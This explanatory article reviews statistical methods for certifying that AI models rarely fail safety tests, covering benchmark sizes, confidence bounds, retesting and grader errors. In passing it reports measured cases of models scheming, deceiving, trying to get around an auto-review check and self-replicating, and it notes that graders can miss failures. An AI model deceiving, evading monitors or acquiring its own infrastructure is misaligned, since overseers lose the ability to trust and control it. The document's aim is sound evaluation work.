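Public safety tests are much smaller than any of these calculations require. Kaur audited eight evaluation suites, which are collections of test prompts that developers and researchers reuse across models. The suites contain between 250 and 2,100 prompts. For five of them, the table shows the 95% upper limit on the failure rate if a model completes the suite with no failures, and the number of failures that limit would allow in 300 million interactions.

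| Suite | Prompts | Ceiling after a clean run | Failures allowed in 300 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.19% | 3.6 million |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 2.9 million |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 2.2 million |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 1.7 million |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 0.14% | 428,000 |

A run of AdvBench with no failures is enough to certify that the expected number of failures in a deployment of 174 interactions is at most one. For SafetyBench, the figure is 701 interactions.

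The largest suite, SafetyBench, is also less relevant than its size suggests. Its questions are multiple-choice, so they test whether a model recognizes safe answers, not whether it will write harmful ones. The subset that Kaur counts has 300 questions in each of seven categories and excludes items with highly sensitive keywords. If a model answered all 300 questions in a category safely, the upper bound on its failure rate there would be about 1%.

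XSTest measures yet another problem, because its 250 prompts are safe requests that a model should not refuse. Kaur acknowledges these differences but puts the suites on one scale because people cite all of them to support the same kind of claim about deployment. Among the five suites in the table, AdvBench is the largest that asks for harmful output.

Kaur also calculates the probability that a system with a given failure rate will produce no failures in testing. If that rate is above the target, this probability is the risk of false certification.

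| True failure rate | 250 trials | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 5,000 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.7% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 60.7% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 95.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

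Seven of the eight existing suites are large enough to keep the risk of false certification below 5% when the failure rate is 1 in 100. None is large enough at 1 in 1,000, and at 1 in 10,000 a tester should expect a clean result from each of them. A system that failed once in 10,000 interactions would produce about 30,000 failures in the chat assistant's deployment, but it would pass the largest suite about four times in five.

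Kaur concludes that safety benchmarks are informative about common failures and that critics who call them nearly worthless have gone too far. This is fair for common failures. By the odds calculation above, 458 clean prompts cut the odds of a 1% failure rate, relative to a 0.5% rate, by a factor of ten, and AdvBench has more prompts than that. But a developer whose system handles hundreds of millions of interactions is mostly worried about much rarer failures, and the same benchmarks provide almost no evidence about those.

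Kaur is less convincing on how large tests could be. The paper takes 100,000 trials as a practical maximum. For failure rates below about 1 in 72,000, a test of that size with no failures cannot halve the odds that the system has that rate rather than one half as high. Kaur recommends that the field stop asking for larger benchmarks for such failures and rely on other kinds of evidence. The limit seems reasonable for long agent tasks, since 100,000 of them would cost $1 million at the assumed price. But 100,000 short chats with automated grading would cost $1,000, so a developer could run many times more.

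Running all 520 AdvBench prompts at one cent a trial costs $5.20, so computing cost does not explain why the suites are so small. The more likely explanation is that people have to write or select the prompts, and that the designers wanted a varied set of harmful requests, not a limit on a rare failure rate. Repeating the same 520 prompts a million times would not make up for having so few, because a tester learns little about other prompts by repeating one.

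### Published results with few or no failures

Developers run some larger tests of their own. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) cite three results for OpenAI models in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. In a 2025 study of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, a version of o4-mini produced no cases of misgrading in 2,800 runs. In 2024, an automated monitor for deception flagged 0.17% of o1's responses to 100,000 synthetic prompts. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes the model's safety tests, reports attempts to get around a check called auto-review in 0.0% of samples.

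The first two results convert easily into ceilings. The table adds an older result that Kaur discusses, from the 2023 model card for Anthropic's Claude 2. In that test, 4 of 328 prompts led to a response that graders judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The ceilings for tests with failures come from the Clopper–Pearson method.

| Result | Failures and trials | 95% ceiling | Failures allowed in 300 million |
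|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini version, misgrading | 0 of 2,800 runs | 0.107% | 321,000 |
| o1, flagged as deceptive | about 170 of 100,000 responses | 0.19% | about 580,000 |
| Claude 2, harmful response | 4 of 328 prompts | 2.8% | 8.3 million |

These tests count different behaviors under different conditions, so the table can't be used to rank the models. The last column shows what each ceiling would mean in a large deployment if the same rate applied to every interaction, which it may not. Misgrading, for example, can happen only when someone asks a model to grade something.

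The o1 test is the largest, but its ceiling is higher than the o4-mini test's because the monitor flagged about 170 responses. That is enough to estimate the monitor's flag rate fairly precisely. With no flags, the ceiling would have been 0.003%, or about 9,000 failures in 300 million interactions. That would certify at most one expected failure over about 33,000 messages, roughly one second of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025.

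Another complication is that the Claude 2 figure counts failed prompts, not harmful responses. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, so the four failed prompts could have produced anywhere from 4 to 20 harmful responses. Kaur points out that a claim about deployment concerns the rate per response, because users receive responses, and that nobody can recover this rate from the published figures.

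Calculating a ceiling from the GPT-6 Astra figure of 0.0% requires the number of samples and the number of failures. With 1,000 samples, 0.0% would mean no failures, since a single failure would be 0.1%, and the ceiling would be 0.3%. With 10,000 samples, up to four failures would round to 0.0%, and the ceiling could be as high as 0.09%. However many samples there were, a rate just under 0.05% would appear as 0.0%, and over 300 million interactions that rate would mean almost 150,000 failures. Publishing both counts instead of the percentage would remove the ambiguity.

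The numbers of failures and trials behind a rate of harmful behavior are often missing from public documents about leading models. In a preliminary review of nine such documents, Kaur found only one result with exact numbers for both. The documents date from 2023 to 2025, so developers may report more now.

A zero can also hide whether safety training has worked. Reichherzer and colleagues studied a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on a programming task that involved comparing two secret codes. The safe method takes the same time whatever the codes are, while an ordinary equality test can leak information through its running time. They trained the model further on secure examples, then looked for the insecure answer in the versions from before and after this training.

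In 2,000 runs of each version, there were usually no failures. Each version would then have the same 0.15% ceiling on its failure rate, so a developer could not tell whether the training had made the insecure answer rarer. Reichherzer and colleagues needed a few hundred thousand runs in total to show that it had.

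## What if a test fails, the model is changed, or testing stops early?

A failed test raises the upper bound on the failure rate, but the certifier can still approve the system if the bound stays at or below the target. Repairing and retesting the system is harder to account for, as is continuing to test until the results look good enough.

### The bound when some trials fail

With no failures, the 95% bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance. With k failures, it is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have had only a 5% chance. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is therefore the value of p that solves

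P(0 failures) + P(1 failure) + … + P(k failures) = α

where each term comes from the binomial formula. For k above zero this generally needs a computer. *CORE-RL* obtains the answer as a quantile of the Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which most statistical software can calculate.

There is a simpler version for rare failures. When n is large and p is small, the number of failures approximately follows the Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected number of failures, μ = n × p. The condition becomes

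e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2! + … + μ^k/k!) = α

and the upper bound on p is μ/n. With k = 0 the solution is μ = 3.00, which is the rule of three. The Particle Data Group's *Statistics* (2026), a reference for physicists who count rare events, lists the solutions for other values of k. At 95% confidence, the 3 in 3/n becomes 4.74 after one failure, 6.30 after two, 7.75 after three and 10.51 after five.

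Suppose the chat assistant fails twice in 30,000 trials and the target is 1 in 10,000. The certifier cannot approve it, because although the observed failure rate is 1 in 15,000, the upper bound is 6.30/30,000, or about 1 in 4,800. A system exactly at the target would have a 42% chance of failing at most twice in 30,000 trials, so the result is weak evidence that the assistant is better than the target. It would have passed with two failures in 63,000 trials.

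### Why a test that allows no failures rejects good systems

Factories face the same choice when they inspect a sample of parts from a supplier. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, describes a plan by its sample size and its "acceptance number", the largest number of defects the sample can contain for the batch to pass. The operating characteristic curve plots the chance of passing against the true defect rate. It shows the customer's risk that a bad batch passes, which corresponds to false certification, and the producer's risk that a good batch fails.

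A plan that allows no failures takes the fewest trials, but it has a high producer's risk, which is the chance of rejecting a system that meets the target. With n = 3/p0 trials, where p0 is the target failure rate, a system whose failure rate is a fraction r of the target passes with probability e^(−3r). At half the target rate it passes 22% of the time, and at a tenth of the target rate 74%. SQC Online's *About Accept-On-Zero (AOZ) Plans* says that the chance of acceptance under such a plan falls fastest at the best quality levels, where producers most want it to stay high.

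Allowing some failures in a longer test helps considerably. The table uses the Poisson approximation for a target of 1 in 10,000, and every plan has a 5% limit on false certification.

| Failures allowed | Trials | Chance of passing at half the target rate | Chance of passing at a tenth of the target rate | Times better than the target to pass 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% | 74% | 58 |
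| 1 | 47,400 | 31% | 92% | 13 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% | 97% | 7.7 |
| 3 | 77,500 | 46% | 99% | 5.7 |
| 5 | 105,000 | 57% | 99.9% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 170,000 | 77% | over 99.9% | 2.7 |

The first allowed failure makes the most difference. It makes the test 58% longer, but a system at a tenth of the target rate then fails 8% of the time instead of 26%. Systems close to the target still need much longer tests. A system at half the target rate needs about 314,000 trials, with up to 22 failures allowed, to have a 95% chance of passing. That is more than ten times the length of the zero-failure test.

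At the one cent per short chat assumed earlier, even 170,000 trials cost $1,700, so the developer of a chat assistant has little reason to choose the zero-failure plan to save money. For agent tasks at $10 each, allowing one failure adds $174,000. The zero-failure plan makes sense for an agent if the developer has good reason to think it fails far less often than the target rate, or if a single failure would stop the release anyway.

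### Fixing the failure and testing again

If a failure would be serious, a regulator may refuse to approve a system with a known fault, however low the bound on its failure rate. Littlewood and Wright (1997) describe such a case in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*. A utility company wanted to show that the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency would fail on at most 1 in 1,000 demands. It planned to run 5,000 realistic simulated emergencies without a failure. For 99% confidence, 4,603 trials without a failure would have been enough, or 6,636 with one failure. But the regulator would have insisted on a repair after any failure, and would then have counted only the trials since the repair.

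Littlewood and Wright object that giving repaired software the same test again ignores its earlier failure. They add that any system will eventually pass if the tester repeats the test often enough, even if nobody repairs anything. Retesting seems cautious because it also gives the software no credit for its earlier successes.

For the chat assistant, suppose the true failure rate is just above the target and each repair leaves it there. Every new 95% test gives the assistant about a 5% chance of passing by luck. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one false certification is

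1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

Repeated testing is much less of a problem when a system's failure rate is far above the target. A system that fails at twice the target rate has about a 0.25% chance of passing each attempt and about a 2.5% chance of passing at least one of ten. Repeated testing is mainly a danger for systems that narrowly miss the target, which are probably the ones developers will be most tempted to test again.

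One remedy is to divide the 5% risk among the attempts. A certifier who will allow ten attempts can run each at 99.5% confidence, which takes 5.3/p0 clean trials, or 53,000 for a target of 1 in 10,000. If the number of attempts is unknown, the certifier can allow a 2.5% risk on the first, 1.25% on the second, and half the previous risk on each later one, so that the total never exceeds 5%. For the same target, the first attempt then takes about 36,900 clean trials, and each later attempt takes about 6,900 more than the one before. Both schemes require the certifier to know about every attempt, but an outside certifier may never hear about tests that a developer ran privately and failed.

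The new test also needs new prompts. Suppose the assistant fails on one request in 5,000 and the failing requests have little in common. A test of 30,000 prompts will find about six of them. If the developer trains the model to handle those six and runs the same 30,000 prompts again, the second run may well have no failures, and the rule of three will give an upper limit on the failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The true rate will still be about 1 in 5,000. The old prompts are useful for checking that the repair worked and did no obvious damage, but once the developer has used them to change the model, they are no longer a random sample of the requests it will receive.

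If a developer changes one line of the assistant's instructions after 29,000 clean trials, the new version is probably very similar to the old one, so throwing away those trials and running 30,000 more can seem wasteful. Littlewood and Wright propose a way to keep the old trials. They start by treating every failure rate as equally likely, pool the trials from before and after the repair, and assume that the repair made the software neither better nor worse.

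Under this rule, the reactor software initially needs 4,602 failure-free demands. If it fails on the 1,000th, it needs another 5,635 failure-free demands after the repair, because an early failure is evidence of a higher failure rate. If it fails on the 4,602nd, it needs only 2,033 more.

Littlewood and Wright dislike this last result because a failed test can make the next one easier. They prefer to require a given probability that the software will survive a set number of future demands. One version requires about a 99% probability of surviving the next 46, which again takes 4,602 demands if none fail. A single failure raises the total to 9,229, and a second raises it to 13,855. If every failure rate is assumed equally likely at the start, the average failure rate after r failures in n demands is (r + 1)/(n + 2). The first failure doubles the numerator, so n must roughly double to bring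 the average back down.

Both rules assume that the repair did no harm, and Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that a bad repair could make the software worse by any amount. The assumption is even harder to defend for a language model, because further training changes parameters that the model uses for all its responses. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) show in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that even when we are sure the new version is better, using beliefs about the old version's failure rate as the starting point for the new one can give optimistic predictions.

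The objection that discarding old trials is wasteful therefore has some force, but keeping them requires an argument about what the change did, which failure counts cannot provide. The simplest way to waste less is to find and repair failures before certification begins, then freeze the system and draw a fresh sample. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, note that a repaired program's remaining failure rate may still need certifying. Their example is an aircraft system that warns pilots too late in one combination of altitude, descent rate and terrain. Finding that combination proves that the fault exists, but the authority also needs to know how often such conditions occur.

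### Certifying many kinds of harm

A developer who tests for ten kinds of harm has ten chances of a false certificate. If the failure rate for every kind is just above its target and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes at 95% confidence is again 40%. As before, testing each kind at 99.5% confidence limits the total risk to 5%, even if the results are not independent. Statisticians call this a Bonferroni correction, and Ray and Thakkar use it to combine bounds on different regions of a program's inputs.

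The correction adds relatively few trials because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of categories. For a target of 1 in 10,000, a single category needs 30,000 trials without a failure. With ten categories, each needs 53,000, and with a hundred, each needs 76,000. The same trials can count for every category if the grader can check each response for every kind of harm.

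The developer doesn't need to correct for testing several categories if it issues a single certificate, and only when every category passes. For that certificate to be false, at least one category must have a failure rate above its target, and that category has at most a 5% chance of passing its own test. Requiring every category to pass makes this an intersection–union test. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) uses one to certify which answer a language model gives most often. The correction is necessary if the developer issues separate certificates or publishes only the categories that passed.

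However, a good system can easily fail if it has to pass every category. Suppose the assistant fails at a tenth of the target rate in each of ten categories, and failures in one category are unrelated to failures in the others. Under the zero-failure plan, it has a 74% chance of passing each category but only a 5% chance of passing all ten. Allowing up to three failures in 77,500 trials per category raises the chance of passing all ten to 92%.

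### Stopping early and checking as results arrive

Testing may end before the planned number of trials because time or money runs out. If there have been no failures, the rule of three still holds for n, the number of trials actually run. Its ceiling of 3/n is wrong only if it falls below the system's true failure rate, p. That takes about 3/p trials without a failure, which has only a 5% chance of happening. A tester can therefore stop a failure-free run at any point, provided that a failure would have meant no certificate.

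The trials must also have been run in random order. Littlewood and Wright say the reactor testers found it convenient to run their simulated emergencies in batches, one type of accident at a time. A tester who does this has to run every batch, because stopping early may leave out whole types of accident. The same problem arises if someone testing a chat assistant sorts the prompts by topic.

Checking the bound repeatedly is riskier when the certifier will accept some failures. Suppose the certifier recalculates the 95% Clopper–Pearson bound after every trial and approves the system once the bound falls to 1 in 10,000. That can happen after 30,000 trials with no failures, 47,400 with one, 63,000 with two, and so on. Any one of these would be a valid test if chosen beforehand, but together they give the system several chances to pass.

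A system whose failure rate is just above the target passes at the first opportunity 5% of the time, at the second another 2.6%, and at the third another 1.8%. If the certifier keeps testing until the system has had a chance to pass with five failures, the total is about 13%. With no limit on the number of trials, a system exactly at the target is certain to pass eventually. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) warns of the same inflation when developers check an updated model by collecting human labels one at a time.

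A certifier can avoid this by planning a few checks in advance and calculating their combined risk. *Attribute Sampling Plans* compares two plans for a batch of 1,000 parts. In the first, an inspector checks 134 parts and accepts the batch if no more than three are defective. In the second, the inspector checks 88 parts, accepts the batch if no more than one is defective, and rejects it if four or more are. With two or three defects, the inspector checks another 88 and accepts the batch if the total is no more than four. Both plans accept a batch that is 5% defective about 8% of the time. For a batch that is 1% defective, the two-stage plan requires checking about 106 parts on average.

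A certifier who checks the results after every trial needs an anytime-valid method, one whose limit on error holds whenever testing stops. Zhou and colleagues use a betting test. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets, trial by trial, that the failure rate is below the target. The odds make the bets fair if the rate equals the target and unfavorable if it is higher. A gambler who can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning 1 into 20 in fair or unfavorable games, a result known as Ville's inequality. The certifier can therefore approve the system as soon as the stake reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of false certification.

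For simple pass-or-fail trials, the tester can choose a hoped-for rate p1 below the target p0. After n trials with k failures, the stake is

W = [(1 − p1)/(1 − p0)]^(n − k) × (p1/p0)^k

Each success raises the stake slightly, and each failure cuts it sharply. If p1 is zero, a single failure reduces the stake to zero, and the stake reaches 20 after 29,956 trials without a failure, as in the zero-failure test. The next table uses a p1 of one tenth of the target.

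| Failures so far | Trials needed in a test planned for that number | Trials needed in the betting test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 33,300 |
| 1 | 47,400 | 58,900 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 84,500 |
| 3 | 77,500 | 110,000 |

Checking after every trial requires 11% more trials if nothing fails and 34% more if there are two failures, but the tester does not have to guess how many failures to allow. Zhou and colleagues show that the number of trials needed is roughly ln(1/α) divided by the stake's average logarithmic growth per trial. By this formula, an assistant whose true failure rate is a tenth of the target needs about 44,700 trials on average, and it is certain to pass eventually. The fixed plan that allows one failure takes 47,400 trials and rejects the same assistant 8% of the time.

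The advantage is larger for systems closer to the target. If the assistant fails at half the target rate and the tester sets p1 at that rate, the betting test takes about 195,000 trials on average, compared with 314,000 for the fixed plan that gives the assistant a 95% chance of passing. But if the tester sets p1 at a tenth of the target, the stake shrinks on average, and the assistant has only about a 51% chance of ever passing. Zhou and colleagues reduce this danger by averaging the stake over bets of different sizes, which slows its growth relatively little.

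A bad system may never fail a betting test, because the stake can keep shrinking forever. The certifier should therefore set a maximum number of trials. Stopping there without certifying the system can't increase the risk of false certification. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) uses a sequential test with three outcomes. The test can find that a model's rate of invalid answers to a question is acceptable, find that it is too high, or end without a decision when the sampling budget runs out.

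Some anytime-valid bounds are a poor fit for rare failures. After n trials without a failure, the one that Mohandas uses gives a 95% ceiling of

√(ln(2 × log₂(2n)/0.05) / 2n)

Because n is under a square root, lowering the ceiling tenfold takes roughly a hundred times as many trials. Reaching 1 in 10,000 would take about 350 million clean trials, compared with 33,300 in the betting test above. Most of the extra trials are due to the type of bound rather than the freedom to stop early. This bound allows for as much random variation as if half the trials failed, but results hardly vary when a system almost never fails. Ray and Thakkar use an anytime-valid bound that adjusts to the observed variation, which makes it much better suited to rare failures.

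## When does a test run count for less than one trial?

The calculations so far count every test run as one full trial. This is correct only if the run's outcome is independent of the others' outcomes and the grader marks it correctly. Many tests meet neither condition, because testers build large numbers of prompts from a few templates and use another model to grade the results.

### Prompts that resemble one another

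Suppose the tester of the chat assistant writes 120 question templates about medicines and fills in each one 25 ways, changing details such as the drug and the patient's age, to make 3,000 prompts. If the assistant gives a dangerous answer to one variant, it is more likely than usual to give one to each of the other 24. The 25 responses therefore carry less information than responses to 25 unrelated questions.

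Researchers who sample animals from herds have the same problem. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) describes the usual correction, which uses the intracluster correlation, ρ, the share of total variance that lies between groups (here, templates). When failures are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that a second variant of a template fails given that the first did. It is 0 if variants fail independently and 1 if all variants of a template fail or succeed together.

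Let m be the number of variants per template. Each outcome has variance σ² = p(1 − p), and any two outcomes from the same template have covariance ρσ². There are m(m − 1) ordered pairs in a template, so the variance of its failure count is

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With independent outcomes, the variance would be mσ². The factor in brackets is called the design effect, and dividing the number of trials by it gives the effective sample size:

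n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

In Kaur's example, each template has 25 variants and ρ = 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is 29% of the number of prompts. The 3,000 prompts then give about as much information as 880 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate after a run with no failures rises from 0.1% to 0.34%. Larger groups reduce the effective sample size further. In one of Stevenson's examples, surveyors studying donated cook stoves visit all 75 households in each of 96 villages, with ρ = 0.2. The design effect is 15.8, so the 7,200 visits give about as much information as 456 independent ones.

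The effective sample size is only a rough guide for rare failures, because the design effect describes the variance of an average, not the chance of seeing no failures. That chance can differ between systems with the same p and ρ. The table shows three ways failures might fall across the 120 templates, all with ρ = 0.1.

| Pattern of failures | 95% ceiling after 3,000 clean trials |
|---|---|
| A few templates fail 10% of the time and the rest never fail | 0.27% |
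| Failure rates vary smoothly between templates (a beta-binomial model) | 0.20% |
| A tenth of failures come from templates that always fail, and the rest are scattered evenly | 0.11% |

The 0.34% figure from the design effect is too conservative in all three cases. Kaur recommends the beta-binomial model where clustering matters and advises against putting the effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials.

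More seriously, a clean run provides no estimate of ρ, because the tester has no failures to compare. Kaur wants evaluators to report either an estimate from the run or an upper limit on ρ, and after a clean run that limit must come from other evidence. Without one, the safe assumption is ρ = 1, so the 3,000 prompts count as 120 and the ceiling on the failure rate is 2.5%. Stevenson reports that ρ is typically below 0.05 for non-communicable diseases and seldom above 0.4, but these figures describe diseases in cattle, and there is little reason to expect language models to match them.

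### Many responses to the same prompt

Sampling the same prompt repeatedly is the extreme case of clustering. Suppose a tester collects 1,000 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and sees no failures. Counting these as a million trials would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 3 in a million, or 900 failures over 300 million interactions.

But the tester has drawn only 1,000 prompts from the population. If one prompt in 1,000 always triggers the failure and the others never do, the test has a 37% chance of including none of the bad prompts. All million responses would then be clean, but the assistant would go on to produce about 300,000 failures. The lowest ceiling that holds however the failures are spread across prompts is 0.3%, the same as after a single response to each prompt.

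Each prompt has its own failure probability, the chance that a randomly sampled response to it is a failure. The failure rate p is the average of these probabilities over the population of prompts. Repeating a prompt gives a better estimate of that prompt's probability, but a tester needs new prompts to learn how the probability varies across the population. By the design effect, 1,000 prompts count for at most 1,000/ρ independent trials, however often the tester repeats them, where ρ is the correlation between results from the same prompt. With ρ = 0.1, the limit is 10,000 trials. If a new prompt costs no more than a repeat, a tester who wants to bound p should use each prompt once.

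Repeats still help find failures that a single response would miss. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, without any tricks to bypass the models' safety training. Each model first answered every request once, always choosing the most probable next word, and then 10,000 times with random sampling. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and answers scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

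| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For most of the requests that Llama-3.1-8B appeared to handle safely, each attempt had a low but nonzero probability of failure. This matters for deliberate misuse because a user can keep sending the same request until one answer is harmful.

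The 74% is the share of requests with at least one flagged answer, not the failure rate per answer. If every request carried the same risk, a failure rate of about 1 in 7,400 answers would produce it. Grading errors could also inflate the figure. A grader that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests, even if the model never failed. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that grading errors are not the main explanation, because the grader's false-alarm rate on that model's answers cannot have been much above 1 in 50,000.

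Rewording a request can also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues found this when they had a model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of almost every request. For Phi-4, the estimated probability was about 1 in a million for a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and 19% for the worst of its paraphrases. Testing a paraphrase therefore does more than repeat the original test, and a clean result on one wording provides little assurance about the others.

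Kim and colleagues varied the names and numbers in arithmetic problems and found that models failed far more often on some inputs than on others. In three pairings of a model with a problem, a single input value accounted for 86%, 82% and 81% of the failures. In one of these, gpt-oss-20b kept getting a multiplication wrong when the fraction of blue golf balls was 2/7. A tester whose variants all used other fractions would have missed 82% of that model's failures on the problem.

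Failures were less concentrated in some problems. Kim and colleagues measured concentration on a scale where zero means the failures are spread evenly, and the most affected part of each problem scored from 0.21 to 0.98. They also found that failures became more concentrated when they took a majority vote over more answers, because voting removes random slips and leaves the errors that a model makes consistently. Repeating prompts is therefore likely to reveal less as a system's random errors become rarer. Later methods use this concentration to estimate failure rates with fewer trials.

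A developer that repeats prompts should publish the number of failures for each one. The Claude 2 model card gave only the number of prompts that failed, which was four. Kaur notes one clue to the rate per response in the card, which reports that about half of the sampled responses went wrong in one of the four cases. If that means two or three out of five, there were between 5 and 18 harmful responses in all, and the rate per response was anywhere from 0.3% to 1.1%.

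### What counts as a trial for a conversation or an agent

The turns of a conversation depend on one another, so the natural trial is the whole conversation. In a test described on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and had another AI model review them for eight kinds of misleading behavior. If the sessions were independent and one of these behaviors never appeared, the ceiling on its rate would be about 1 in 1,400 sessions, however many turns each session had.

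An expert who tries to provoke a failure by sending a hundred prompts, adjusting each one in light of the last answer, has also run only one trial, according to Kaur. A second trial means starting again with a different person or random seed and carrying nothing over. If ten independent campaigns all fail, the upper bound on the chance that the next one succeeds is 26%. Counting the prompts as 1,000 separate trials would lower that bound to 0.3%, and Kaur considers this the most likely way for an evaluator to misuse the arithmetic in its own favor.

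For agents, developers may know the failure rate per step but need the rate per task. If each of L steps fails independently with probability r, the chance that a task contains a failure is

1 − (1 − r)^L

A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 per step becomes about 0.2% for a task of 200 steps. If the steps are not independent, the number of steps times the rate per step (L × r) is still an upper limit, and the true rate per task is lower when failures bunch together in a few tasks.

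Counting steps instead of tasks as trials does not lower the ceiling on the failure rate per task. After 3,000 clean tasks of 200 steps each, a tester could claim 600,000 clean steps and a ceiling of 1 in 200,000 per step. Converting that back to tasks gives 0.1%, the same ceiling the 3,000 tasks give directly. If the agent's real tasks have 2,000 steps, the ceiling rises to about 1% per task. This assumes that later steps are no riskier than early ones, which the tester cannot check with shorter tasks.

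### Tasks with several milestones

Some harms require an agent to complete several steps in sequence, such as setting up its own computing infrastructure. In these cases, the certifier wants to rule out the agent's success. Because complete successes are rare, evaluators often divide the task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state at each one.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes a result of this kind from Phuong and colleagues (2024). The task had four milestones, and two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone. Counting each try at one milestone as an attempt, the paper calculates how many attempts a deployed agent could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

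The clean record covers 169 attempts, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof, if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps each milestone it has passed.

The gap comes from the number of ways to succeed. At 97.5% confidence, forty failed runs are consistent with a chance of success as high as 8.8% at each milestone. With resets, the agent needs four successes in a row. At that rate, the probability is about 6 in 100,000 from any starting point, and 169 attempts contain 166 possible starting points. When progress is kept, the four successes don't have to be consecutive, and the chance of getting them is 0.8% within ten attempts and 1.2% within eleven.

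For B attempts, k milestones and a small success probability p at each, the approximate chance of finishing is

B × p^k with full resets, and (B × p)^k / k! with progress kept

These two rules require very different numbers of test runs. Suppose a task has four milestones, and evaluators want to certify that the chance of completing it within a million attempts is at most 1 in 10,000. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that this takes about 1,200 clean runs with full resets and about 16 million if progress is kept. An agent that saves files and notes as it works is probably closer to the second case.

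The certificate also assumes that the success rates measured from prepared states are at least as high as the agent's rates in deployment, whatever has happened before. The test does not check this. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might skip a milestone or find another route, and cite earlier evidence that milestone methods can underestimate how often an agent completes the whole task.

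A shared cause can also break the assumption. Suppose that in 5% of deployments something makes every attempt succeed, and that in the others every attempt fails. Fresh runs at each of two milestones would succeed 5% of the time, which suggests a 0.25% chance of passing both, but the true chance is 5%. Testing complete runs avoids this problem, but the evaluator then again needs about 3/p0 of them.

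### Failures that the grader misses

Suppose the grader catches a fraction s of real failures and never flags a good response. A system with failure rate p then produces flags at a rate of s × p, so a run with no flags limits s × p instead of p. The number of trials needed at 95% confidence becomes

n ≈ 3 / (s × p0)

Animal health authorities use the same reasoning to show that a region is free of a disease. A review of their methods by Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) gives the chance of detecting an infection as 1 − (1 − p × s)^n, where n is the number of animals tested, p is the share of animals infected, and s is the share of infected animals that the test detects.

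For a target of 1 in 10,000, a grader that catches 80% of failures raises the requirement from 30,000 trials to 37,500, and one that catches half raises it to 60,000. These increases are fairly small, as long as s, the share of failures the grader catches, is accurate for the failures this particular system produces. A grader built on a similar model may share the system's blind spots. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently strong misaligned system could produce harmful answers that evade detection. If the grader catches almost none of the failures that matter, no practical number of trials is enough.

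### False alarms

Graders also flag some good responses, and for rare failures this is usually the bigger problem. If f is the false-alarm rate, the share of responses that the grader flags is

s × p + f × (1 − p)

If the grader wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 good responses and the system fails once in 10 million trials, the grader raises about 10,000 false alarms for every real failure. Certifying that failure rate takes about 30 million trials even with a perfect grader. Over that many trials, this grader would flag about 30,000 good responses, so the tester would never see a record with no flagged failures.

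A tester can allow for the expected false alarms. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) certifies a model when the share of trials flagged is far enough below f + (s − f) × p0, the share expected from a system exactly at the target. The table shows how many trials a flawless system would need for an even chance of passing if the grader catches 90% of failures and the tester knows both of the grader's error rates exactly.

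| Target rate | Flagged share, flawless system | Flagged share, system at the target | Trials needed | Trials needed with no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.10899% | about 365,000 | 33,300 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 0.100009% | about 330 billion | 33 million |

Once false alarms greatly outnumber real failures, lowering the target failure rate tenfold takes about a hundred times as many trials, because the tester has to distinguish between two nearly equal shares of flagged trials.

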